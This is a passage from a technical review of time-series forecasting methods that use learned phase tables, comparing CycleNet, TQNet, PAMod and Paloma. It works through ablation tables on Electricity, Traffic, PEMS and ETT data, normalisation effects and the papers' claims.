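A ranking like this mixes the effect of the cycle table with every other difference between the models. To isolate the table's effect, Lin and colleagues trained five backbones on Electricity and Traffic with and without residual cycle forecasting, again with 96 hours of input. The linear layer and the MLP used instance normalisation in both cases. The figures below are averages over the four horizons.

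| Backbone | Electricity MSE, alone | with table | Traffic MSE, alone | with table | Traffic MAE, alone | with table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.215 | 0.170 | 0.623 | 0.485 | 0.372 | 0.313 |
| MLP | 0.198 | 0.168 | 0.512 | 0.472 | 0.328 | 0.301 |
| DLinear | 0.210 | 0.169 | 0.625 | 0.516 | 0.385 | 0.326 |
| PatchTST | 0.193 | 0.168 | 0.462 | 0.468 | 0.292 | 0.275 |
| iTransformer | 0.178 | 0.163 | 0.428 | 0.451 | 0.282 | 0.277 |

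Adding the learned cycle to the linear layer lowers its MSE by 17% to 29% on Electricity, depending on the horizon, and by 20% to 26% on Traffic. Stronger backbones gain less. On Electricity, the five models' MSEs range from 0.178 to 0.215 without the learned cycle and from 0.163 to 0.170 with it. Most of the difference between a single linear layer and a Transformer on this dataset therefore seems to have come from how well each one forecast without information about the hour of the week.

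On Traffic, by contrast, adding the learned cycle raises PatchTST's MSE by about 1% and iTransformer's by about 5%, though it lowers their MAE by 6% and 2% respectively. The Traffic results also weaken one claim about the main comparison. PatchTST alone has an MSE of 0.462 in Lin and colleagues' own run, but 0.481 in the published figures they copied for the main comparison. With the lower figure, PatchTST would have beaten both versions of CycleNet on Traffic.

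### Most of the gain is the day of the week

A 96-hour window contains four daily cycles but only four-sevenths of a weekly one. The experiments with different cycle lengths, described in the previous section, show that the learned table mainly supplies the weekly cycle. On Electricity, a daily table hardly helped, so nearly all of the improvement comes from differences between days of the week. On Traffic, a daily table achieved 0.027 of the total error reduction of 0.165.

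The errors at different horizons support the same conclusion. A linear layer can copy the reading from the same hour of an earlier week only if that reading is in the input window. With 96 hours of input, the window contains the reading from one week earlier for forecasts 73 to 168 hours ahead, and the reading from two weeks earlier for forecasts 241 to 336 hours ahead. This pattern repeats every 168 hours. The second column of the next table gives the share of forecast hours for which the window contains such a reading.

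| Horizon | Same hour of the week in window | Electricity, linear | with table | Traffic, linear | with table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 25% | 0.197 | 0.141 | 0.645 | 0.480 |
| 192 | 50% | 0.197 | 0.155 | 0.598 | 0.482 |
| 336 | 57% | 0.212 | 0.172 | 0.605 | 0.476 |
| 720 | 53% | 0.253 | 0.210 | 0.643 | 0.503 |

Forecasts normally get worse further ahead. Without the table, however, the linear layer is no better at 96 hours than at 192 on Electricity, and it is clearly worse at 96 on Traffic. For most hours in the 96-hour forecast, the input window doesn't include the same hour a week earlier. The table removes this anomaly on Electricity and almost removes it on Traffic, and it reduces error most at 96 hours on both datasets.

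The effect should be larger still when the window covers only a fraction of a day. The PEMS traffic data have a reading every five minutes, so 96 steps cover eight hours of a 288-step daily cycle. Lin and colleagues forecast 12, 24, 48 and 96 steps ahead on the four PEMS datasets. Averaged over all of them, CycleNet/Linear has an MSE of 0.149, which is 71% lower than the 0.514 of RLinear, which has the same linear layer and normalisation but no learned cycle. This comparison overstates the benefit of the learned cycle, because the mean of an eight-hour window depends on the time of day and normalisation therefore makes RLinear much less accurate. At 96 steps, RLinear's error exceeds 1 on all four datasets. CycleNet/Linear's average MSE is 53% lower than that of DLinear, which has no normalisation and scores 0.320.

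### A longer window removes much of the gain

If the learned cycle mainly supplies what the input window lacks, a longer window should make it less useful. Lin and colleagues provide evidence on this in an experiment designed to compare four decomposition methods: residual cycle forecasting, DLinear's moving average, SparseTSF's folding, and the learnable moving average from the 2024 model Leddam. Each method fed a linear layer that received 336 steps of input, and none of the models used instance normalisation. The table gives MSE averaged over the usual four horizons.

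| Dataset | Learned cycle | Learnable average | Moving average | Folding | Linear layer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.418 | 0.427 | 0.425 | 0.424 | 0.427 |
| ETTh2 | 0.451 | 0.455 | 0.471 | 0.460 | 0.460 |
| ETTm1 | 0.349 | 0.365 | 0.367 | 0.362 | 0.362 |
| ETTm2 | 0.266 | 0.273 | 0.280 | 0.290 | 0.269 |
| Electricity | 0.157 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.172 | 0.167 |
| Solar-Energy | 0.220 | 0.253 | 0.254 | 0.255 | 0.253 |
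| Traffic | 0.423 | 0.434 | 0.434 | 0.435 | 0.434 |
| Weather | 0.245 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.246 | 0.245 |

The three methods that work inside the window perform about the same as the plain linear layer, as expected from the equivalence of linear forecasters. The learned cycle has the lowest error on every dataset except Weather. But its error is only about 6% lower than the plain layer's on Electricity and 2.5% lower on Traffic, compared with more than 20% lower for the 96-hour window. The reduction stays near 13% on Solar-Energy, and there is none on Weather.

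The smallest differences in this table should be treated with caution. DLinear scores 0.471 on ETTh2 here but 0.421 in another comparison in the same paper, although both use 336 input steps. That gap of 0.050 is more than five times the learned cycle's lead of 0.009 on the dataset.

The experiments with 96 and 336 steps also differ in normalisation, which the linear layers used only at 96 steps. The normalisation ablation helps separate the two effects because it includes CycleNet/Linear without normalisation at 96 steps. It lacks a plain linear layer trained the same way, but the published DLinear results can stand in for one because DLinear can represent the same forecasts as a plain linear layer. The next table uses this comparison to show how adding the cycle table changes average MSE.

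The table also lists how periodic each dataset is, using a measure from *When Does Retrieval Help Time-Series Forecasting?* by Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026). They removed the linear trend from the data, then calculated the share of a typical channel's remaining variation that lies at the dataset's most common dominant period. They did not include Solar-Energy.

| Dataset | Share at dominant period | 96 steps, normalised | 96 steps, not normalised | 336 steps, not normalised |
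|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.60 | −21% | −21% | −6% |
| Traffic | 0.31 | −22% | −22% | −3% |
| Weather | 0.20 | −7% | +10% | 0% |
| ETTm1 | 0.16 | −6% | −6% | −4% |
| ETTh1 | 0.14 | −3% | −4% | −2% |
| ETTm2 | 0.09 | −5% | −9% | −1% |
| ETTh2 | 0.08 | +2% | −4% | −2% |
| Solar-Energy | – | −14% | −28% | −13% |

On Electricity and Traffic, the reduction is the same with and without normalisation, so the longer window must account for nearly all of the later decline. The gains in the normalised column also follow the strength of the periodicity quite closely. But Electricity and Traffic have both strong periodicity and a cycle longer than the window, so we can't determine from these eight datasets how much each contributes.

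Cakiroglu and colleagues attached a small memory to a forecasting model, which looked up what had followed similar three-step patterns in the training data. In 1,656 runs on artificial series, they varied the input window, cycle length and horizon separately, with three random seeds per setting. The window length at which the memory stopped helping was correlated with the cycle length (0.71) and much less with the horizon (−0.23). The benefit almost vanished when they replaced the cycle with patterns that recurred at random times, which left no phase to identify. On the real datasets, wherever the memory had helped with 12 steps of input, it had stopped helping by 96. They did not test CycleNet, whose table has an advantage over the memory because it identifies the phase from the clock, so it can still supply the day of the week when the input covers only 96 hours.

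A learned cycle does not always help when the window is very short. Cakiroglu and colleagues tested *GTR*, a later add-on that also stores a learned value for each position in the cycle, on the first 20 channels of Electricity and Traffic. With the window cut to 12 steps, GTR raised the errors of six backbones by an average of about 20%. *Enhancing Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Global Temporal Retrieval* (2026), which introduced GTR, reports that GTR's accuracy on Electricity remains stable as the window shrinks, while the errors of other models grow rapidly. The two results are hard to reconcile without a test that uses the same channels and backbones.

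### Solar power and the value of a long average

Window length alone does not explain the result on Solar-Energy. The readings are ten minutes apart, so a 336-step window covers two and a third daily cycles, yet the learned cycle still reduces the MSE by 13% and the MAE by 19%.

A likely explanation is that two days of input are a poor guide to a typical day's sunshine. If both were cloudy, a linear layer receives two low curves and can only combine and rescale them. The table holds an average over about 255 training days, so the forecast can return to a normal curve after bad weather. The table also encodes when night falls, and even a simple forecast can be nearly exact for the hours of zero output. The average helps even though the training data run from January to mid-September of 2006 and the test data from late October to December, when days are shorter.

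On Electricity, a longer input window can partly replace the learned cycle. Without normalisation, CycleNet/Linear with four days of input and a plain linear layer with two weeks both have an average MSE of 0.167. On Traffic, the same comparison gives 0.489 for CycleNet and 0.434 for the plain layer. Two weeks of recent readings must therefore contain something useful about traffic that a long-run weekly average and four days of data do not, perhaps recent changes in the weekly pattern.

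Ait Yahia and colleagues averaged the released logs of CycleNet/Linear and found that it also benefits from more input, though not without limit:

| Dataset | 96 steps | 336 steps | 720 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.433 | 0.416 | 0.430 |
| ETTm1 | 0.386 | 0.355 | 0.355 |
| Weather | 0.255 | 0.242 | 0.238 |
| Electricity | 0.170 | 0.158 | 0.157 |
| Traffic | 0.486 | 0.421 | 0.406 |

Very little of the learned cycle's advantage seems to remain at 720 steps. Ait Yahia and colleagues fitted plain linear layers by regularised least squares. On Electricity, these layers have an MSE of 0.133 at a horizon of 96, against 0.128 for CycleNet/Linear, and 0.203 at 720, against 0.197. On Traffic the differences are 1% and 2%. On ETTh1 at 720 hours the plain layer has a much lower MSE than CycleNet/Linear, 0.434 against 0.477. The comparison is only approximate, because the fitting procedures differ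 and the least-squares models had their regularisation tuned on validation data.

CycleNet also compares less well with other models when the input window is longer. Lin and colleagues reran the other models for this comparison after fixing an error in the shared test code that discarded the last batch of data. With 336 steps of input, one of the two CycleNet versions had the lowest average MSE on five of the eight datasets, ahead of PatchTST and DLinear. With 720 steps, one of the two had the lowest on only three (ETTm2, Electricity and Solar-Energy). SparseTSF had the lowest on ETTh1 and ETTh2, and SegRNN, a recurrent network that reads the window in segments, had the lowest on the other three.

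### Where the table raises the error

The learned cycle fails most clearly on ETTh2. With normalisation and 96 hours of input, RLinear has an MSE of 0.420 at a horizon of 720 hours and CycleNet/Linear has 0.457, so adding the table raises the error by 9%. The table lowers the error slightly at 96 and 192 hours and raises it slightly at 336. An MLP also does better without the table at 720 hours, with an MSE of 0.438 against 0.442. Cakiroglu and colleagues found that the most common dominant period in ETTh2 is near 960 hours, or 40 days, which they attribute to trend. Such data contain little daily pattern for the table to capture, and any noise it fits is added to every forecast. A wrong cycle length can also do harm, as the weekly table did on ETTh1 in the previous section.

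On some of these datasets, normalisation affects the forecasts more than the learned cycle does. The figures below are for CycleNet/Linear with 96 input steps, again averaged over four horizons.

| Dataset | With normalisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.432 | 0.437 |
| ETTh2 | 0.384 | 0.535 |
| ETTm1 | 0.386 | 0.378 |
| ETTm2 | 0.272 | 0.319 |
| Electricity | 0.171 | 0.167 |
| Solar-Energy | 0.307 | 0.236 |
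| Traffic | 0.486 | 0.489 |
| Weather | 0.255 | 0.292 |

Removing normalisation raises the error on ETTh2 by 39%, while removing the table lowers it by 2%. On Electricity, the table matters and normalisation makes almost no difference. Lin and colleagues conclude that normalisation is essential to CycleNet but does not explain its lead over other models, many of which also use it. This is fair for the strongly periodic datasets, but on ETTh2 the table gives CycleNet no advantage.

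The effects of the cycle table and normalisation can depend on each other. On Weather, the table helps when normalisation is used, but without normalisation CycleNet/Linear does 10% worse than DLinear. The training data end in September and the test data come from late autumn, so a table on the original scale may carry over daily swings that are too large for the season. Normalisation can shrink these swings. Part of the gap may also be due to differences in training, because DLinear's figures come from other researchers' runs.

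### Traffic and its extreme readings

CycleNet's weakest result is on Traffic, where CycleNet/MLP's error is 10% higher than iTransformer's. Lin and colleagues give two reasons. First, CycleNet forecasts each sensor separately, while iTransformer combines information from all of them. Second, the extreme readings discussed in the previous section (those more than six standard deviations from the mean) distort the learned average, causing a few large errors that affect the MSE more than the MAE. *Mamba time series forecasting with uncertainty quantification* (2025) also reports occasional very large errors on Traffic and attributes them to rare, extreme congestion.

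The PEMS sets also record road traffic but contain far fewer extreme readings, so they can be used to test this account. CycleNet/MLP's average gap to iTransformer shrinks from about 10% on Traffic to about 5% on PEMS. Lin and colleagues take this as support for their account, but the results on the four individual PEMS sets do not support it.

| Dataset | Extreme readings per channel | CycleNet/MLP | iTransformer | CycleNet's gap |
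|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 23.8 | 0.472 | 0.428 | +10% |
| PEMS08 | 4.8 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0% |
| PEMS07 | 3.5 | 0.113 | 0.101 | +12% |
| PEMS03 | 0.9 | 0.118 | 0.113 | +4% |
| PEMS04 | 0.1 | 0.119 | 0.111 | +8% |

PEMS08 has the largest number of extreme readings of the four datasets, but there is no gap in error between CycleNet/MLP and iTransformer on it. PEMS04 has almost no extreme readings and a gap of 8%, and the gap on PEMS07 is larger than on Traffic. The gap also grows with the horizon, which the outlier explanation does not predict. One hour ahead (12 steps), CycleNet/MLP equals or beats iTransformer on three of the four datasets, but eight hours ahead its error is between 5% and 27% higher.

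The separate treatment of sensors is a better explanation for the PEMS results. CARNet uses the same 288-step cycle and 96-step window but combines information across channels, and its average MSE on PEMS07 is 0.070, well below both models in the table. Combining channels does not solve the problem on Traffic. *CARNet Cycle-Conditioned Core Aggregation and Redistribution for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* reports that CARNet's MAE there is 0.270, better than iTransformer's 0.282, but its MSE is 0.469, about the same as CycleNet's. A second model with a learned cycle therefore shows the same mixture of small typical errors and a few large ones. Outliers remain a possible explanation on Traffic, although the rough calculation in the previous section suggests that distorted averages alone would raise the MSE by far less than the observed 0.02.

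Other causes could produce the same pattern. The Traffic test period runs from August to December 2016 and includes Thanksgiving and Christmas. A model that uses the weekday will forecast a rush hour on a holiday Thursday, producing a large error at every sensor at once. Training settings may also contribute. The results for iTransformer without the table are identical to its originally published figures at every horizon, so the 5% increase may partly reflect a difference between two research groups' runs. Differences of that size occur even between models that can represent the same forecasts. With the table, DLinear scores 0.516 on Traffic and a linear layer without normalisation scores 0.489. Training on Traffic with the extreme readings clipped would test the outlier explanation directly, but Lin and colleagues report no such experiment.

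They also did not add the table to iTransformer on the PEMS data. The nearest evidence is from *Enhancing Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Global Temporal Retrieval*, which combined GTR with iTransformer and reduced its MSE by 62% on PEMS03 and 38% on PEMS04. This suggests that cycle information can help a model that already combines channels, at least on traffic data with few extreme readings. But a 62% reduction from the 0.113 in the results table above would give 0.043, less than half of CARNet's 0.092 on the same data, so the experiment must have used a different set-up or a much weaker baseline.

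### Training time

CycleNet reduces parameters and arithmetic much more than it reduces time. Lin and colleagues measured these on the Electricity dataset with a 96-hour window and a 720-hour horizon, using a single RTX 4090 graphics card.

| Model | Parameters | Multiply–add operations | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEDformer | 17.98 million | 4.41 billion | 238.7 |
| PatchTST | 10.74 million | 25.87 billion | 129.5 |
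| iTransformer | 5.15 million | 1.65 billion | 35.1 |
| CycleNet/MLP | 0.47 million | 0.13 billion | 30.8 |
| CycleNet/Linear | 0.12 million | 0.02 billion | 29.6 |
| DLinear | 0.14 million | 0.04 billion | 18.1 |

CycleNet/MLP needs about a twelfth of iTransformer's arithmetic but trains only 12% faster. Aligning the table with each window takes 12.8 seconds per epoch, 43% of CycleNet/Linear's total, and most of that work runs on the CPU rather than the GPU. Lin and colleagues say the faster lookup of October 2024 runs at two to three times the original speed, which would cut the alignment time to between 4 and 6 seconds. CycleNet/Linear would then take 21 to 23 seconds per epoch, still somewhat longer than DLinear.

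## Changing levels and linked variables in TQNet, PAMod and Paloma

CycleNet's table stores one average value for each phase and channel, which leaves out much of what is regular about a series. For example, a traffic jam at one road sensor soon reaches the next, readings at 8 a.m. may vary far more from day to day than readings at 4 a.m., and a rush hour follows a quiet night every weekday. Three later models, TQNet, PAMod and Paloma, still look up trained numbers by phase, but they do more with them than subtract a cycle and add it back.

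### Using the phase to combine channels

Lin and colleagues presented TQNet in 2025, a year after CycleNet. It combines channels through attention. Each channel has three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Attention compares one channel's query with the keys of all channels, and the better the match, the more that channel's value contributes to a weighted average:

weights = softmax(QKᵀ/√L),  output = weights · V

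The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. iTransformer computes queries, keys and values from the current window, while TQNet computes only the keys and values from it. For the queries, TQNet reads L entries, starting at the window's phase, from a table with W trainable numbers per channel, the same shape as CycleNet's. Two windows W steps apart therefore have the same queries.

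For example, suppose three road sensors have the four normalised readings below. Sensor A normally follows the same pattern as B, so its stored query is (1, 1, −1, −1), but roadworks have disturbed its latest readings. (A trained model would first multiply everything by learned matrices, which the example leaves out.)

| Sensor | Readings | Score, stored query | Weight | Score, A's readings as query | Weight |
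|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1, 1, 1, −1 | 0 | 0.12 | 2 | 0.79 |
| B | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 2 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.11 |
| C | −1, −1, 1, 1 | −2 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.11 |

The forecast for A relies mostly on B when TQNet uses the stored query, but mostly on A's own disturbed readings when it uses those readings as the query. TQNet then adds the original window to the attention output and passes each channel through a small MLP to get the forecast.

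The table affects the forecast only through these weights. With a single channel, the softmax would give a weight of 1 for any query, so the phase would not affect the forecast. Although TQNet uses the lookup from residual cycle forecasting, it is therefore not a form of that method.

Lin and colleagues argue that a query trained on many windows at the same phase averages out the disturbances in those windows. Their derivation is informal, since it assumes that training pulls queries towards the matching keys. Their plots for the Traffic dataset support the claim, because the correlations between the learned queries look much more like those of the whole training set than the correlations within one window do.

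With 96 steps of input, TQNet had the lowest or second-lowest error among ten models on 22 of 24 measures (MSE and MAE for each of twelve datasets). Its MSE was 18% to 34% lower than CycleNet/MLP's on PEMS03, PEMS04 and PEMS07, about 6% lower on Traffic and Solar-Energy, and 2% lower on Electricity. On ETTm2, which has only seven channels, it was 4% higher.

To test whether the mixed design matters, the paper also trains versions that take queries and keys from the same source. The table gives average MSE.

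| Dataset | Both from window | Queries from table, keys from window | Both from table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.175 | 0.164 | 0.179 |
| Solar-Energy | 0.208 | 0.198 | 0.213 |
| Traffic | 0.426 | 0.445 | 0.429 |
| PEMS03 | 0.114 | 0.097 | 0.111 |
| PEMS04 | 0.112 | 0.091 | 0.113 |
| PEMS07 | 0.094 | 0.075 | 0.092 |
| PEMS08 | 0.170 | 0.142 | 0.174 |

TQNet's combination is the best on six of the seven datasets. On Traffic it has the highest MSE of the three but the lowest MAE, as happened when CycleNet's table was combined with iTransformer, and the extreme readings in that dataset may again contribute. In the last column, the weights depend only on the phase, not the current readings, yet the results are about as good as in the first column.

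A second ablation suggests that phase information matters more than combining channels. On PEMS03, a plain MLP has an average MSE of 0.135. Adding only attention lowers it to about 0.11, adding only the table lowers it to 0.102, and adding both lowers it to 0.097. On PEMS04 and Electricity, too, the table alone achieves more than 80% of the total improvement. Attention still helps, but much of its benefit overlaps with the table's.

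The cycle length W matters for TQNet as it does for CycleNet. On Electricity, TQNet is most accurate at W = 168, which is one week, and nearly as accurate at 336, which is two. At 24 it misses the weekly pattern, and at 23 or 167 it does worse. Even W = 1 is better than no table, because a single number per channel lets the network tell the channels apart.

*Paloma*, which presents a different model, also reports large losses in accuracy when W is next to the true cycle length, such as 23 or 25 for a daily cycle in hourly data. It suggests that such a dip could help locate an unknown cycle, though the autocorrelation function is a more direct way to find the length. The common-divisor rule from the CycleNet experiments offers a simpler explanation of the dip, since neighbouring whole numbers never share a divisor greater than 1. A length of 35 has the same problem for a 24-hour cycle, although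 it is not close to 24.

Lin and colleagues note that TQNet's advantage shrinks as the window grows. A long window contains more of each channel's own history, which partly replaces information from the other channels.

### When the window's mean and spread mislead

Instance normalisation rescales the forecast by the mean and standard deviation of the input window, which works only if the next few hours have a similar mean and standard deviation. Suppose an eight-hour traffic window ends at 6 a.m. with a mean of 50 vehicles and a standard deviation of 10, and the following hours have a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 60. If the backbone outputs 1, meaning one standard deviation above the mean, the forecast is 60 vehicles. The correct value would be 360, but the backbone would have to output 31 to produce it.

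This shift happens every weekday, so a model can learn it. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *PAMod*, describe such series as

X = μ(τ) + σ(τ)·Z

where τ is the phase, μ(τ) and σ(τ) are the typical level and spread at that phase, and Z behaves in the same way throughout the cycle. CycleNet's table represents only μ. If a model also knows σ, it can correct the normalisation. With window statistics m and s and a backbone output f, the forecast becomes

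x̂ = s·[(1 + α(τ))·f + φ(τ)] + m

In the traffic example, α = 5 and φ = 25 give 10 × (6 + 25) + 50 = 360.

PAMod does not apply this formula to the output. It changes the input instead:

1. Normalise the window, then pass it through a linear layer that produces 4L hidden values and sets negative ones to zero.
2. Look up two embeddings, which are lists of trainable numbers, for the window's phase.
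3. Multiply the hidden values by a projection of one embedding and add a projection of the other.
4. Convert the result back to L values and add it to the normalised window.
5. Forecast with an MLP and reverse the normalisation.

Zhou and colleagues borrow two terms from radio engineering, calling the multiplication "amplitude modulation" and the addition "phase modulation". However, the added term shifts the level of the series, not its timing.

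Their abstract describes the equivalence between this procedure and a denormalisation that varies with phase as mathematically proved. The derivation is an approximation. It assumes that the network is nearly linear and that the adjustments are small, which values of 5 and 25 are not. The equivalence fails even for an exactly linear backbone. If A holds its weights and each window value xᵢ becomes (1 + αᵢ)xᵢ + φᵢ, the output is

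A·diag(1 + α)·x + Aφ

where diag(1 + α) is the matrix with the factors 1 + αᵢ on its diagonal. The term Aφ is an intercept that depends on the phase, which CycleNet/Linear also has. The other term gives every phase its own weights. For example, if A averages two readings and α = (1, 0), the weights change from ½ and ½ to 1 and ½. No rescaling of the old forecast would have the same effect.

The extra freedom may well be more useful than the denormalisation it is meant to imitate. Unlike CycleNet/Linear, PAMod can learn that an unusually high reading persists at some hours but not at others.

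The multiplicative embedding also makes the model larger, since by the paper's definition it has W × D × L entries. For Electricity that is 168 × 321 × 96, or 5.2 million, which is 96 times the size of CycleNet's table and about as many parameters as all of iTransformer. Zhou and colleagues claim five to ten times fewer parameters than Transformer-based models, but this can only be true for datasets with few channels.

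### Where PAMod's gains come from

Zhou and colleagues report that PAMod reduces MSE by 4% to 16%, but they don't name the model they compare it with. Compared with TQNet, PAMod's reduction is in that range on seven of the twelve datasets, at 16% on PEMS08 and 4% to 6% on the other six. On Weather and Traffic the reduction is 1% to 3%. On Electricity, Solar-Energy and PEMS07, PAMod's MSE is higher than TQNet's, by 1%, 4% and 7% respectively. Compared with TimeEmb, a 2025 model that separates a stable component from a changing one, PAMod reduces MSE by at most 3% on the four ETT datasets.

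They also removed or replaced parts of the model. The figures below are averages over all twelve datasets at a horizon of 96 steps.

| Version | MSE |
|---|---|
| Full PAMod | 0.210 |
| Without the additive embedding | 0.214 |
| Without the multiplicative embedding | 0.234 |
| The two embeddings swapped | 0.215 |
| CycleNet's learned cycle in place of both | 0.215 |
| A sine function of the phase in place of both | 0.221 |
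| No information about the phase | 0.289 |

Replacing both of PAMod's embeddings with CycleNet's learned cycle keeps 94% of the improvement over the version without phase, so most of PAMod's benefit comes from having phase information in any form. The rescaling that distinguishes PAMod from CycleNet lowers the error by another 2%.

In the table, removing the multiplicative embedding reduces accuracy much more than removing the additive one, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multiplication. Each channel has its own multiplicative embedding, while all channels share the additive one, so removing the multiplicative embedding also removes the model's information about individual channels' cycles. Swapping the two embeddings reduces accuracy only slightly, which suggests that having channel-specific values matters more than whether the model multiplies or adds them.

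The training loss could also have helped. PAMod minimises absolute errors in both the forecast and its Fourier transform, whereas CycleNet and TQNet minimise squared errors. A model trained on absolute errors should do especially well on MAE, and in the main comparison PAMod has the lowest MAE on all twelve datasets but the lowest MSE on only seven.

Zhou and colleagues retrained PAMod with squared error at the 96-step horizon, which makes it possible to check.

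| Model and training loss | Average MSE | Average MAE |
|---|---|---|
| PAMod, absolute error with Fourier term | 0.210 | 0.253 |
| PAMod, squared error | 0.210 | 0.255 |
| TQNet, squared error | 0.221 | 0.272 |

Overall, PAMod's loss accounts for about a tenth of the model's lead over TQNet in MAE and none of its lead in MSE, but this varies by dataset. On Electricity, the loss accounts for the whole lead in MAE, since PAMod scores 0.226 with its own loss and 0.229 with squared error, the same as TQNet. The test covers only this horizon, so the loss may matter more at 720 steps.

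### Paloma and the structure left in the residual

Paloma starts from what remains after CycleNet subtracts its cycle. It plots CycleNet's learned cycle for two Electricity customers next to each customer's true average week. For a customer with regular weeks, the two curves nearly coincide. For a customer whose peaks vary widely in height, the learned cycle departs substantially from the average, and Paloma concludes that varying peaks prevent CycleNet from learning a consistent pattern. Paloma doesn't measure the gap, and its evidence for this conclusion is a plot of a single channel.

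A gap of this kind is not necessarily a fault. The table and the backbone share the work, so the table need not equal the average. Instance normalisation adds another reason. Suppose the backbone forecasts a residual of zero. In a window with standard deviation s, the forecast error is then s(z − q), where z is the normalised reading and q the table entry. Squaring the error gives each window a weight of s², so the best entry is

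q = Σ s²z / Σ s²

If a calm week has s = 10 and a peak of z = 1, and a busy week has s = 30 and a peak of z = 2, the best entry is (100 × 1 + 900 × 2)/1000 = 1.9, while the plain average is 1.5. So when peak size varies, the learned cycle can differ from the average even if training has worked perfectly.

The second piece of evidence is that, for the customer with regular weeks, the residual's standard deviation is clearly higher around phases 20, 90 and 140 of the 168-hour week. Paloma then built artificial series by adding Gaussian noise to the learned cycle, and the residual's spread was nearly the same at every phase. Tests with four other kinds of noise, including pink noise, whose slow fluctuations persist over time, also showed no consistent link between spread and phase.

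They generated the noise independently of the phase, so they could hardly have found a link between the two. The experiment shows that real residuals are not noise of constant size, but it doesn't show that they are predictable. If readings at 6 p.m. scatter three times as widely as readings at 4 a.m., but evenly around the cycle, the best single forecast for 6 p.m. is still the cycle's value at that hour. The paper also proves that subtracting the average leaves the variance at each phase unchanged, but the same is true of subtracting any constant, so the proof isn't evidence of predictability either.

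Uneven noise can still affect how a model should use its input. Suppose a customer's level has risen, and the residuals at 4 a.m. and 6 p.m. each give an estimate of the rise, with noise variances of 1 and 9. The plain average has an error variance of (1 + 9)/4 = 2.5. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 reduce it to 0.81 × 1 + 0.01 × 9 = 0.9. A model that knows the phase can learn to give noisy hours less weight, which is another argument for weights that vary with phase.

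Paloma provides for this with two extra tables of the same shape as the cycle table. One controls a "rotation". The network computes two versions of the residual, u and v, makes v orthogonal to u (so that their dot product is zero), and combines them as

u·cos θ + v·sin θ

The angle θ comes from the table. At 0° the output is u, at 90° it is v, and other angles give mixtures. It is not strictly a rotation, because u and v can differ in length and every feature has its own angle. The other table supplies offsets and factors between 0 and 1, which shift and rescale a third version of the residual. Paloma adds the results, combines the sum with a projection of the original window, and forecasts with a linear layer.

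Unlike CycleNet, Paloma never adds the cycle back to its forecast. In the DEPTS experiments, this omission harmed performance the most. Paloma can still identify its position in the cycle because its output layer receives information from both the window and the residual, whose difference is the cycle.

Removing both modules raises Paloma's average MSE by 2% to 6% on the six datasets tested. On ETTh1, the MSE is 0.428 without them, compared with 0.421 for the full model and 0.457 for CycleNet/MLP. Most of the gain over CycleNet on that dataset must therefore come from other changes, such as the shortcut for the original window or the weighted training loss. The paper does not test Paloma trained with ordinary squared error.

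### The three models side by side

The Paloma paper does not compare its model with TQNet or PAMod, but all three papers use the same datasets, horizons and 96-step window. The table gives average MSE.

| Dataset | CycleNet/MLP | TQNet | PAMod | Paloma | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.457 | 0.441 | 0.413 | 0.421 | 0.454 |
| ETTh2 | 0.388 | 0.378 | 0.360 | 0.361 | 0.383 |
| ETTm1 | 0.379 | 0.377 | 0.363 | 0.363 | 0.407 |
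| ETTm2 | 0.266 | 0.277 | 0.263 | 0.267 | 0.288 |
| Electricity | 0.168 | 0.164 | 0.165 | 0.166 | 0.178 |
| Solar-Energy | 0.210 | 0.198 | 0.206 | 0.197 | 0.233 |
| Traffic | 0.472 | 0.445 | 0.434 | 0.461 | 0.428 |
| Weather | 0.243 | 0.242 | 0.239 | 0.231 | 0.258 |
| PEMS03 | 0.118 | 0.097 | 0.091 | 0.094 | 0.113 |
| PEMS04 | 0.119 | 0.091 | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.111 |
| PEMS07 | 0.113 | 0.075 | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.101 |
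| PEMS08 | 0.150 | 0.142 | 0.119 | 0.111 | 0.150 |

On Electricity, the errors of all four models with a phase lookup are within 0.004 of each other. The improvements over CycleNet are largest on the PEMS datasets. There, PAMod and Paloma have errors 17% to 26% lower than iTransformer's, even though they forecast each sensor separately, as CycleNet does. This casts doubt on the previous section's tentative explanation that CycleNet trails iTransformer on PEMS because it forecasts each sensor separately. With only eight hours of input, using the phase more flexibly apparently compensates for the missing information from other sensors.

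None of the four beats iTransformer's MSE on Traffic. Paloma has the lowest MAE, 0.260 against iTransformer's 0.282, so most of its errors are small but a few are very large.

All three add-ons have also been attached to existing models, which allows a more direct comparison of how they supply the phase. The figures are average MSE on Electricity with 96 hours of input. The first column comes from the two later papers, and CycleNet's own runs differ from it by at most 0.002.

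| Backbone | Alone | With CycleNet's table | With TQNet's attention | With Paloma's modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 0.210 | 0.169 | 0.182 | 0.169 |
| PatchTST | 0.191 | 0.168 | 0.171 | 0.172 |
| iTransformer | 0.176 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.165 |

Subtracting the cycle and adding it back works at least as well as the newer methods for every backbone, so the case for the newer methods depends on data like PEMS, where their results are mixed. On PEMS03, TQNet's attention raised DLinear's MSE from 0.265 to 0.282, although it lowered the MAE, while Paloma's modules reduced the MSE to 0.099.

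### Shifts that do not recur

PAMod assumes that windows at the same phase have the same distribution in every cycle. Some violations of this assumption do more harm than others. If all traffic in the earlier example halves, the night window has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 5. The learned correction then puts the centre of the morning forecast at 5 × 25 + 25 = 150, half of the old 300, which is correct. But if only rush-hour traffic halves, because more people work from home, the night window is unchanged and PAMod still forecasts 300. Zhou and colleagues list abrupt changes outside the learned pattern among PAMod's limitations.

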